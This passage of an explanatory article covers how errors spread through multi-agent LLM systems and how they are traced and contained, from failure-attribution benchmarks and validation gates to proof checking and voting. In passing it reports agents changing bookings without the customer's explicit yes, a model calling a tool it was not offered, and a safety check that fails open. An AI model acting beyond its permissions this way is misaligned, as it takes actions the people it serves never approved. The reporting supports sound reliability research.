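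A spare route can also help with wrong content if it branches off before the error. When the researchers altered the worker's evidence on its way to the next agent, Flat succeeded about 42 percentage points more often than the other two workflows. When they altered an observation before the worker used it, the difference was at most 0.3 points.

In the heat-pump example, if the report on July to December got lost on its way to the analyst, a second copy would fill the gap. But if the research agent had labelled the half-year figure "2025 sales", a second copy would only repeat the mistake. The analyst would need another agent to look up the year's sales separately, preferably in a different source. It would also need an instruction to find out why one figure is 40,000 and the other 80,000.

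## Can the component that started a failure be identified afterwards?

If no agent compares the two figures, the writer agent publishes a paragraph saying that heat-pump sales fell. A developer who wants to prevent a repeat has to work out which agent went wrong, and when. Researchers call this failure attribution, which means identifying the agent and the step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. MAST's labels describe the kind of failure but not where it started. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, points out that cascades make attribution harder because they obscure the original cause.

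### Working back from the wrong paragraph

A log of the heat-pump run might contain four steps:

1. The orchestrator tells the research agent to return a single number.
2. The research agent finds 40,000 for January to June and returns "40,000".
3. The analyst agent calculates a fall of 33%.
4. The writer agent publishes a paragraph saying that sales fell.

The user sees only step 4, but neither the writer nor the analyst made a mistake of its own.

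*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the cause of a failure in a way that much later work uses. A step in a failed run is a decisive error if the run would succeed after replacing that step with a correct one, keeping everything before it, and letting the rest follow from the change. If several steps meet this condition, the earliest counts as the cause.

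The last rule matters because a correct paragraph at step 4 would also have prevented the failure. The earliest correction that works is at step 1, assuming that the research agent would then have reported the dates and the analyst would have used them. But the decisive error isn't always at the start of the chain. In an example from *DeFA* (2026), a web agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, an assistant makes the decisive error when it compares two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the resulting count.

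The definition fails when a run contains two mistakes that would each spoil the result. Suppose the analyst also divides by the wrong year's sales. Correcting only the instruction or only the division still leaves a wrong percentage, so neither mistake counts as decisive. Zhang, Yin and colleagues avoid this by assuming that every action after the corrected step is also correct. The orchestrator is then blamed for the whole failure, and the label omits the faulty division, which still needs fixing. Some newer work allows several answers. *ASCon* (2026) defines the task as finding a set of faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps, and *SIRCA* (2026) uses 50 telecommunications runs that can each have more than one root cause.

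Researchers also disagree about how to treat missed chances to recover. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. Suppose the heat-pump team had included a reviewer responsible for checking dates, who missed the error. Under their definition, the reviewer would be at fault, because the team could still have recovered until the review. Under the earlier definition, the orchestrator would still be at fault. A developer might want to fix both, but in a benchmark with one right answer, only one of them counts as correct.

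### Reading the log whole, step by step or in halves

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built the Who&When benchmark from 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. Of these, 126 are short logs from automatically assembled teams, and 58 are mostly longer logs from Magentic-One. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling them. The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the labelled agent and step in three ways:

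- **Whole log:** the model reads the entire log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Halves:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, receives only that half, and repeats this until one step is left.

The table shows the averages over short and long logs, with and without the correct answer to the task.

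| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Halves | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The often-quoted 53.5% and 14.2% therefore come from different methods, and the 14.2% is barely better than guessing. Reading the whole log helps a model compare the agents, but the model can miss a single detail in a long text. In a search by halves, a wrong choice in the first round permanently rules out the right step.

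Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) tested several on part of the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the right step in 52.4% of short logs, and Opus 4.8 did so in 39.3% of long ones. Opus 5 identified the right agent in 82.1% of long logs. The percentages for long logs are consistent with a test set of only 28, in which case 39.3% is 11 logs and small differences between models mean little.

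Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to find the failing step from a model's internal activations. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe identified the failing step in 47.6% of short logs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. They conclude that models' activations contain more information about the failure than their answers do. But the probes were trained on labelled logs from the same benchmark, so some of their accuracy may come from learning where mistakes tend to occur.

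### Replaying the run with one step corrected

Instead of judging a log by reading it, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, test the definition directly:

1. Starting at the first step, a model that knows the correct answer proposes a small correction that does not give the answer away.
2. The system continues from the corrected step.
3. If the run succeeds, that step is the decisive error. If not, the procedure restores the original step and tries the next one.

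They also planted errors in successful runs and kept the runs that then failed, since the planted error was the known origin of the failure. This gave them more than 2,000 labelled runs, which they used to train a small model to find the decisive step in a log. When the model was not given the correct answer to the task, it found the right step in 37.3% of Who&When's short logs and 20.7% of its long ones.

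In one run, a team of agents had to find the region with the highest sales of infant formula. An untrained version of the small model attributed the failure to a code error at step 6. The trained model traced it to step 2, where a web agent had downloaded a file with the wrong date, although the evidence for this appeared only at step 11.

Replay can also identify the wrong step, because agents don't behave the same way every time. If a fresh attempt at a task succeeds three times in ten, a rerun from step 1 will succeed about as often even when the correction makes no difference. The published procedure reruns each correction once and stops at the first success, so it can pick an early step by chance. Rerunning each correction several times would reduce this problem but take more compute.

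Chen, Wang and colleagues used replay more sparingly on TraceElephant, their benchmark of 220 failed runs from three systems. A model picked steps from the log where the failure had likely started, then reran the system from those points. This correctly identified the step in about seven more runs, raising step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. Agent accuracy rose from 65.9% to 66.7%.

### Checking constraints at each step

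*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge model more evidence before it decides. A model first writes rules from the tools' specifications and any written policy, then adds rules based on earlier steps as it goes through the log. For example, if an assistant says that a shop has 11 T-shirt options, that number must match the product list the tool returned. Code or a language model checks each rule that applies and records violations with their evidence. The judge model uses this record to name the first failure from which the run did not recover.

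In the heat-pump run, a rule that annual figures must cover twelve months would have flagged the bare figure of 40,000 if the log included the sales table.

The test used 170 failed runs, mainly with GPT-5. The table slightly favours the method because it compares the judge alone with the method's best result from several settings.

| Runs | Median steps | Right step, judge alone | Right step, best setting |
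|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-service incidents | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Mixed set from earlier benchmarks | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |
| Retail customer service | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Magentic-One | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |

The 82.5% is less impressive than it looks because there were so few steps to choose from in those runs. That result also came from using a checklist of failure types without the record of violations.

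A real violation can still mislead the judge. In one Magentic-One run, the orchestrator planned as if it had downloaded a PDF, though it had not. The judge attributed the failure to a safety block at step 51, which was only a later symptom.

### Longer runs and disagreeing experts

Accuracy is lower on the longest runs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs in *LongRCA Bench*, with an average of 156 steps. Typically, another 48 steps followed the step labelled as the origin of the failure. In one run, an agent planning a trip mistook a nightly hotel price for the price of two nights. A later check corrected the food budget but left the hotel total unchanged.

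Their method retrieves suspicious steps from the log, along with any instructions the agent had received. The model then checks whether the error was already in those instructions. In the heat-pump run, this check would trace the error from the research agent back to the orchestrator. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the method found the right step in 24.1% of runs, compared with 13.2% for the best existing method. On a subset of 200 runs, the highest step accuracy with any model was 31.5%. On the full set, the method identified the right role in 51.1% of runs, but always choosing the role most often at fault for each kind of task would have scored 40.3%.

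People also find it hard to identify where a failure started. When two annotators labelled the same run for LongRCA Bench, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts mark every faulty step in 289 logs for *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that at least one had marked.

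According to In and colleagues, models score badly largely because benchmarks accept only one answer. Models did well when the researchers compared their rankings of the steps likely to have caused a failure with experts' combined rankings. The criticism is fair, but ranking likely steps well achieves less than finding the step that needs fixing. Experts also reviewed the final LongRCA labels, so not every mismatch between a model's answer and a label is a matter of opinion.

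### What a trace has to record

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of its cases, a developer could not reliably find the cause from the log. When they removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system from their own traces, step accuracy fell from 30% to 17%. In the heat-pump run, a log of outputs might show only that the research agent wrote "40,000", so a developer could not tell whether the agent had ignored the dates or had been told to return a single number.

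OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, can supply part of this information. It represents a run as a trace made up of spans, each of which records one operation. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, present a tool that adds such records to an existing team of agents:

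| Operation | Main information recorded |
|---|---|
| Agent step | Agent and turn number |
| Message | Sender, receiver, channel, message ID, preview and hash |
| Tool call | Tool, call ID, and optionally a preview and hash of its arguments |
| Model call | Provider, model, request ID, and optionally a preview and hash of the input |

A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and it changes if the text changes. If the hashes at the sender and receiver differ, something altered the message on the way. The tool also attaches tracing information to each message to link the receiver's record to the sender's.

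These records are enough to follow a message, but not a fact in a shared file. If one agent opens the sales spreadsheet before a correction and another opens it afterwards, both make the same tool call with the same arguments. The trace should therefore also include the file's version or a hash of the returned contents. It should record the source of each claim too, so that a developer can follow the published paragraph back to the 33%, then to the 40,000, and then to a table headed "January to June". Hashes and previews can't replace the full text, but traces may contain sensitive data, so the full text must be stored carefully.

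The tool can also inject a fault and record the run in the same format as a normal one, but it does not yet compare the two runs automatically or rank likely causes.

### Help for a debugger or automatic repair?

Current methods are good enough to help a person search for where a failure started. On LongRCA Bench, the best method came within five steps of the labelled origin in 37.4% of runs, which can save a lot of reading in a 156-step log. Barke and colleagues report that their cheaper setting costs $0.18 per run, while their annotators needed at least 20 minutes. Diagnoses are also more reliable when combined across many runs. On Who&When's Magentic-One logs, all three methods of reading the logs correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures, even though they usually got the individual steps wrong. A developer with many failed runs can therefore use the combined diagnoses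 to decide which agent to improve first.

Repairing a run in progress is much harder. The benchmarks contain only runs known to have failed, and often include the correct answer. During a run, the agents lack this information, and the first symptom may not have appeared yet. Early errors have the most time to spread and can also be the hardest to locate. In TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, step accuracy was 52% for errors in the last third of the run and 8% for those in the first third.

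A wrong diagnosis can leave the original error in place. *DataTrace* (2026) tests agents that look for the cause of data problems. It found that a model tended to trace errors in the right direction but stop about one hop short of the source, so a rollback to that point would keep the error.

The evidence is better for using a diagnosis to retry a failed run. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used their model to diagnose failed runs and gave the diagnoses to the systems before they tried again. Performance rose by between 4.8% and 14.2% over three rounds. But in one comparison, feedback from CRITIC, an older method running on GPT-4.1, lowered accuracy by 5.5%.

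A safer design would let the model decline to answer. In *DataTrace*, GPT-5 mini named no cause in 60% of cases, but was exactly right in 88% of the rest. A coding team with thorough tests and reversible changes could reasonably act on such diagnoses automatically. A person should confirm the diagnosis before the system places an order or publishes a report, since about one in eight would still be wrong.

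## Can checks and typed contracts between stages stop an error?

A validation gate is a check that a result must pass before the next stage may use it. It acts earlier than diagnosis, which usually comes after the damage. Many gates enforce a typed contract, a machine-checkable statement of what a handoff must contain and what conditions it must meet. The contract can cover a handoff's form, its agreement with known rules, and its truth, but code can test form and rules far more easily than truth.

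### Form, rules and truth

Suppose the contract for the heat-pump figure requires a number of units, a start date, an end date and a source. It also contains two rules: an annual figure must cover twelve months, and a change of more than half from the previous year needs a person's approval. Here is how three versions of the research agent's handoff would fare:

| Handoff | Form: every field present, with the right type | Rules: twelve months, change of no more than half | Truth: the sales table supports it |
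|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000, no dates | Fails | – | – |
| 40,000, January to June 2025 | Passes | Fails | – |
| 40,000, January to December 2025 | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The January-to-December version is the dangerous one because it passes the checks. It is complete, it covers twelve months, and a fall of one third is within the limit. An agent that has to fill in the dates could easily write it by mistake, if it treats a figure on a page about 2025 as covering the whole year. Required fields make omissions visible, but they can also lead an agent to guess the missing information.

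The gate can catch this error only if it has the sales table. If the table is structured data, code can compare the dates. If the figure comes from a PDF report, a language model may have to check whether the passage supports it, and that model can also be wrong. Even a perfect comparison shows only that the figure matches its source, and the source may be wrong.

### How many errors get through a gate

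Suppose 1,000 results reach a check and 10% of them are wrong. The check rejects 80% of the wrong results and 5% of the correct ones. It therefore stops 80 of the 100 wrong results and 45 of the 900 correct ones, and lets 20 wrong and 855 correct results pass. The share of wrong results falls from 10% to about 2.3% (20 of 875).

In general, if a share w of results is wrong, and the gate catches a share c of those and rejects a share f of the good ones, the wrong share of what passes is:

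w(1 − c) / [w(1 − c) + (1 − w)(1 − f)]

A second gate helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. In this table, both gates have the same catch rate and false-alarm rate, and their false alarms are independent.

| | Wrong results | Good results | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any gate | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| After one gate | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| After a second gate that errs independently | 4 | 812 | 0.5% |
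| After a second gate that misses the same errors | 20 | 812 | 2.4% |

In the last row, the second gate removes no more errors but rejects 43 more good results, so the wrong share rises slightly. Two gates often miss the same errors because they rely on the same information. Two reviewers who read the analyst's text but not the sales table would probably both accept the wrong year. The code reviewer who checked a program against the planner's incomplete plan had the same problem.

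The share of a gate's alarms that are false also rises as the agents before it improve and make fewer errors. Of the 125 results that the first gate stopped, 36% were good. If only 1% of the incoming results were wrong, the same gate would stop 8 wrong results and about 50 good ones, so roughly 86% of its alarms would be false.

### Seven gates without a language model

Elina (2026), in *Maat*, describes a system that checks handoffs with ordinary code, so the same handoff and settings always produce the same verdict. Maat's seven gates cover:

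- the plan for the work
- the contents of each handoff
- how thorough the checks should be
- whether agents keep to their roles
- whether agents are still running properly
- when to cut off an agent that keeps failing
- whether names, identifiers and values stay consistent across handoffs

Other rules encode the limits of a particular business. In a demonstration, a pricing agent applies a 40% discount although the customer's contract allows only 10%. The message is well-formed and the arithmetic is right, so the next agent would issue the invoice if Maat's discount rule didn't stop the handoff. In another test, the consistency check caught the same product listed at €27.99, €21.99 and €19.99 in three online marketplaces.

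As Elina acknowledges, Maat can reject a false statement only if the statement breaks an encoded rule. Under the contract above, Maat would therefore accept the January-to-December heat-pump figure.

Elina tested Maat on six simulated workflows with 6 to 15 agents each, running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The first version of the paper reported gains in every workflow. Elina later found that three of the scoring programs had counted any early halt as a success, and then read all 94 halts by hand. Of these, 45 stopped the planted defect, 13 stopped a real but unplanted defect, and one was a sensible referral of an undecided insurance claim. The other 35 (37%) were false alarms on correct work.

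The corrected results depend heavily on how those halts count. The table compares scores with and without Maat.

| Workflow | Change in score, leaving out halts without a verified defect | Change in score, counting those halts as failed work |
|---|---|---|
| Business sales, from lead to invoice | +29.1% | −15.9% |
| Hospital triage | +11.1% | −60.8% |
| Software development | +0.8% | −23.1% |
| Mapping a company's processes | +7.7% | +7.7% |
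| E-commerce | +10.6% | +8.3% |
| Health insurance claims | +19.1% | −21.1% |

The middle column makes Maat look better than it is because it leaves out many of the runs that went badly. For hospital triage, only 9 of 25 pairs of runs remained. The right-hand column is a worst case, since a person could review a halted result and release it. Software development gained least in the middle column, probably because its agents often went back to the original specification, which gave them another way to catch errors.

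All 35 false alarms came from faults in Maat itself. In 22 cases, Maat had carried over its failure count from earlier trials and switched to its strictest setting, which ignored source information the agents had supplied. In eight, it treated a legitimate empty answer, such as "no allergies", as missing. In four, it compared a correct decision to pay nothing with the amount for a valid claim. Elina has fixed these faults but tested the fixes only by replaying saved outputs.

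A gate that raises no alarm can be misleading too. Elina points out that a rule may raise no alarm because it reads the wrong field, or because the test never produced the defect the rule was written to catch. Developers therefore need to test each rule with both a broken handoff and a correct one. Outsiders can't fully test Maat's rules this way, because Elina's company, SynWe, keeps its method for building them private.

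### Withholding a tool until it is safe to use

A contract can also govern the order of actions. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a Python library that gives an agent a "typed session", a set of states with a list of tools available in each. A refund agent might begin with only a tool for verifying the customer's identity. Once verification succeeds, the agent can propose a refund, but only a person can approve it. The model never receives a tool that the current state forbids, and if it calls one by name anyway, the library rejects the call before it has any effect.

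Sikaroudi tested this on 50 airline customer-service tasks, in which the agent had to get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking. The simulated customers first replied with something like "just do it and stop asking", and said yes only if the agent asked again. The standard agent changed bookings without a yes in 29 of its 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and in 13 of 50 with GPT-4.1, while the Concordat agent never did.

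That zero is guaranteed, because the gate and the measurement use the same definition of "yes". The more useful findings are that the standard agent often broke the rule and that enforcing it had little effect on how many tasks were completed. With Haiku, the Concordat agent completed 105 of 128 runs, compared with 112 for the standard agent. With GPT-4.1, it completed 22 of 50 tasks, compared with 20. Neither difference was statistically significant. The standard agent never broke the rule when customers were cooperative.

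In the first set of Haiku runs, the benchmark gave full marks to 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change because the booking ended up as expected. A gate on the process can therefore catch violations that a check of the final result misses.

The test for consent was crude, since it would accept "yes, but not that one". The experiment also used a single agent, so it doesn't show how well typed sessions would work across a team. In the heat-pump example, a developer could withhold the publishing tool until an agent had compared the figure with the sales table. This would ensure that the agent made the comparison, but not that it did so well.

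### What developers check in practice

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how 40 popular open-source agent systems guard against bad model output. The study covered 496 call sites, the places where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply. Some replies went on to other models, in chains of up to 12 steps.

The researchers found 5,017 constraints around these calls. Code enforced 78% of them, but 67% of the constraints in the prompts were only requests to the model. These included 268 that code could have checked, such as a limit on the length of a list.

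After a call, programs had more mechanisms for recovering a usable reply than for validating it. The most common ones extracted and cleaned up the usable part of the reply (557 constraints) or handled errors and retried (479). Far fewer checked the reply's structure and types (284), or whether a value was on an approved list or within a range (114). Cleaning up a reply keeps a pipeline running, but it can also help a wrong value reach the next stage.

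To judge whether the checks were adequate, Weng and colleagues had one language model describe each call's purpose. Another used that description, without seeing the code, to derive a contract listing the necessary constraints, and human reviewers corrected the results. Although 82% of call sites had code checks both before and after the call, only 5.3% met their whole contract. Other analysts might have written somewhat different contracts, but that would hardly close so large a gap.

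Many checks were too narrow. STORM, a research-writing system, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No". A lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer counts as approval.

A check can also "fail open", or let everything through when it breaks. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional safety check that asks a model whether a proposed action follows a policy. If the request fails, or the model's reply is empty or unreadable, the check returns "allow". Two later checks would block the action if they received an error, but they receive an ordinary approval instead. The first check's failure therefore stops the other two from working, which is worse than all three missing the same kind of error.

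Weng and colleagues ruled out 83% of the gaps as security threats, often because an independent check stopped the bad value or nothing important used it. They traced the most relevant of the rest to 60 underlying weaknesses and triggered 38 of them in tests. Triggering the weakness in one system, JARVIS, required no attacker, because in all five runs the model chose a tool it had not been offered. A small code fix stopped the original problem in all 38 cases, but only 23 of the fixes had no known bypass.

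### An instruction, a filter or a gate with a fallback?

In *From Prompts to Contracts*, Ahn and Kim (2026) compared three ways of enforcing the same rules on an agent that writes briefings about Korean companies. The agent must not recommend buying or selling shares, or reveal internal identifiers. They ran each method 120 times with Claude Sonnet 4, including 30 runs with questions designed to provoke a violation.

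| Method | Violations that reached the reader | Ordinary questions refused | Provocative questions blocked | Runs with a useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | 30 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| External filter | 0 | 4 | 28 | 88 |
| Code gate with a fallback | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 |

When only prompt instructions enforced the rules, the model broke a rule in every run where a user pressed it to, and in none of the ordinary runs. The airline tests showed the same pattern.

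The filter and the code gate both kept every violation from the reader. The gate did better mainly because it could replace a rejected answer with a briefing that ordinary code assembled from a template, while the filter could only redact the answer or refuse to give one. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for having a safe fallback than for a particular way of detecting violations.

Ahn and Kim also tested the gate's checks by breaking one part of a valid answer at a time. The checks caught all seven changes, including a missing source link and a claim about the wrong company. The briefings could use only claims from an approved list of 113, each linked to a source. They confirmed that the references led to claims on this list, but not that the claims were true, so a wrong sales figure on the list would pass every check and appear in a briefing with a source link.

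### Holding back individual claims

A gate for free text can't rely on fixed fields. *From Spark to Fire*, which proposed the epidemic-style model of how errors spread, also describes a layer that sits between agents and checks their messages claim by claim. It keeps a lineage graph, a record of every claim, where it came from and which other claims support or contradict it. Each message goes through these steps:

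1. A language model splits the message into separate factual claims.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with those already confirmed in the graph. It marks a claim green if the confirmed claims imply it, red if they contradict it, and yellow if they do neither.
3. Green claims go through. Yellow ones go through with a warning or to a further check against outside evidence, depending on the mode.
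4. If any claim is red, the layer holds back the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a limited number of attempts, it removes any claim that is still red and sends the rest.

In Speed mode, the layer never checks yellow claims further. In Balanced mode, it checks those from influential agents, such as the one that combines the results. In Strict mode, it checks them all.

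The researchers planted false claims in teams built with MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph. Some claims were plain statements, and others were framed as company policy or an urgent security fix. The table shows averages over these settings.

| Protection | Runs whose final result avoided the false claim | Runs with a usable result that avoided it | Tokens per usable run | Seconds per usable run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
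| Agents review their own output | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail, which screens whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| A guard on which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Lineage graph, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Lineage graph, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Lineage graph, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

AGrail kept the false claim out of the final result in 79% of runs, but it often left the team with nothing useful to deliver. Strict mode used nearly three times as many tokens as Speed mode and produced only five more usable runs per hundred, so it makes sense mainly where a mistake would do serious damage.

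The 89% is an average, and in one LangGraph setting Speed protected only 58% of runs. The further checks used a knowledge base that the researchers had built themselves. A team doing open-ended research may have no such reference, and more of its claims would then stay yellow.

The researchers also tested the layer with parts removed. Without the step that splits messages into claims, 40% of runs avoided the false claim. When the layer still checked claims but could not block them, only 3.1% did, compared with 2.2% with no protection. A warning is almost no use if the system doesn't act on it, as when the security analyst correctly named the compromised machine and the lead agent overruled the analyst.

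A layer that checks claims against a lineage graph can preserve an error if it confirms the wrong claim first. Suppose it confirms "2025 sales were 40,000" from a careless news report. If another agent later finds the correct total of 80,000, the layer flags the correct figure because it contradicts a confirmed claim. The layer therefore needs a way to reopen confirmed claims when better evidence arrives.

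### Proof checkers

In mathematics, a gate can come much closer to testing whether a claim is true. Lean, the proof language from the Fermat project, catches effectively 100% of invalid steps unless the checker has a bug.

Checks between stages make it possible to combine the work of many fallible agents. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents spent 24 days translating the classification of finite simple groups into Lean. The theorem lists all the building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 authors. The Lean version has 43.1 million lines, far more than anyone could review by hand.

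The project also found mistakes that human reviewers had missed. Most were minor, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) proves it by a different route. Checking only whether the theorem was true would not have revealed the error, but the checker also required a valid proof.

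Proof checking is now fast enough to use during large projects. Martin reports that dozens of agents completed the first full Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, before the team of 1,000 reproduced it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models formalized the theorem in 30 hours in pre-release testing.

### What a proof checker cannot judge

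Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement someone wrote, but not that this is the statement they meant. Suppose a definition in the classification theorem accidentally made one entry on the list cover every finite group. The theorem would then be easy to prove and have almost no content, and Lean would accept it. Someone who understands the mathematics has to read the statement and every definition it depends on. These are far shorter than the proof, so people have much less to check, but a mistake in them would undermine everything built on the theorem.

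A proof also depends on its axioms, the statements it assumes without proof. In *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, van Doorn (2019) stated the classification theorem for finite simple groups in Lean years before a full Lean proof existed. To leave out proofs, van Doorn added an axiom under which any statement counts as proved. This was a sensible way to state the theorem precisely, but the same axiom would also let Lean accept a false theorem. Anyone who relies on a checked proof should therefore check its axioms, which Lean can list automatically.

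Most agent work can't be completely proved correct, because its premises are claims about the world. Lean could confirm that going from 60,000 heat pumps to 40,000 is a fall of one third, but someone would still have to open the sales table to find out that the 40,000 covers only half a year.

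## Which architectures keep a fault inside one component?

Even a good gate lets some errors through, so engineers also limit how far errors can spread. They divide a system into containment regions, whose boundaries keep a fault in one region from damaging the others, much as bulkheads confine flooding to one compartment of a ship. Agents are harder to isolate because they have to exchange results, and a wrong sales figure passes between them the same way a correct one does.

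### Spare copies, second versions and circuit breakers

In 1956, John von Neumann published a method for building a reliable machine out of unreliable parts. The machine runs several copies of each part and passes on the output that most of them produce. This works against random faults, but copies of one program all contain the same bugs. In N-version programming, separate teams therefore write programs to the same specification, and the system compares their results. Recovery blocks, which Brian Randell described in 1975, run one version at a time. If the result fails an acceptance test, the system restores its earlier state and tries another version. This takes less computation than running every version, but errors that the test misses still get through.

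The bulkhead pattern, named after the partitions in a ship's hull, gives each service its own pool of workers or connections, so a service that hangs can't use up the capacity that others need. The drawback is idle capacity in the other pools. A circuit breaker counts failed calls to a component and stops calling it after a set number. After a pause, the breaker lets one trial call through and reconnects the component if the call succeeds. Until then, the system has to work without that component. A breaker also prevents a flood of retries. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) points out that retries add load just when capacity has fallen.

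A circuit breaker reacts only to visible failures, so a research agent that keeps returning 40,000 will never trip it. Software can also hide a visible failure. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in the Who&When benchmark, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator and ended the run. In 25 of them, the surrounding program then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. With an error message, the user would at least have known that the run had failed.

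### How much does voting help?

Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, a single error spoils it, and an agent errs on 1% of steps. The agent completes the task correctly with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Suppose instead that three agents do each step separately and pass on the majority's answer. If their errors are independent, at least two of them err on a given step with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The chance of completing the task correctly rises to about 74%.

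The result is very sensitive to shared errors. If all three agents share a tenth of their errors, those errors alone make the vote wrong on 0.1% of steps.

| Who does each step | Chance that the step goes wrong | Chance that all 1,000 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1% | 0.004% |
| Three agents with independent errors | 0.03% | 74% |
| Three agents that share a tenth of their errors | 0.12% | 29% |
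| Any number of agents that share a tenth of their errors | At least 0.1% | At most 37% |

Extra voters multiply the cost, but in this example no number of them can lift the chance above 37%.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions rarely failed, but two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, far more often than independence predicts. Programmers working separately can still make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so N-version programming may help much less than multiplying the versions' failure rates suggests.

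### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, and made every move correctly.

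A new agent handled each move. Its prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and it replied with the next move and the resulting position. The system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, then gave the position from that answer to the next agent.

If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers are identical (the worst case), the right answer wins a step with probability

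1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

where k is the lead required. With 1% errors and a lead of three, all the moves would be right about 34% of the time. A lead of four would raise this to 99%. The model usually erred on the order of once in a thousand answers, so a lead of three was enough. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which keeps long tasks affordable.

The system also discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format. Most programs try to repair such answers, but Meyerson and colleagues found that these answers often came with confused reasoning. When they repaired malformed answers instead, more steps had wrong answers in both of the first two votes. Even with discarding, one step needed 18 rounds of voting, so the errors were not perfectly independent.

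Few tasks suit this design. Someone has to know the plan in advance and divide it into small steps. A short description of the current state must contain everything each agent needs, and the system must be able to recognize when two answers are the same. If each agent has to take several steps before a vote, the cost grows exponentially with the number of steps, because long answers rarely match exactly. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary code could also have solved this puzzle. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where agents also had to divide up the task themselves.

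The most important condition for voting is that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. Suppose 60% of agents mistake the half-year heat-pump figure for a full year's sales and 40% read it correctly. If voting continues until one answer leads by three votes, the correct reading wins only 23% of the time, so voting passes the error to the analyst more often than a single agent would.

### Do different language models make different mistakes?

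Using several models should make shared errors rarer, but by less than the number of models suggests, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. For 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random guesses. For 349 models on a harder set, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

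Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Some questions are also faulty. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got "wrong", and attributed some of the agreement to flaws in the test. The agreement rates also don't include how often both models are wrong, so they can't be used directly in the voting calculation.

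*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured how shared errors affect a majority vote. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Part of that gap probably arises because weak and strong models had equal votes. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote discarded a correct answer on about 14% of them.

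Mixed teams can still pass errors along. In the AI Village, agents from more than one company spent days looking for a made-up contact list. Reid and colleagues conclude that diversity can weaken a cascade without preventing it.

### Byzantine faults

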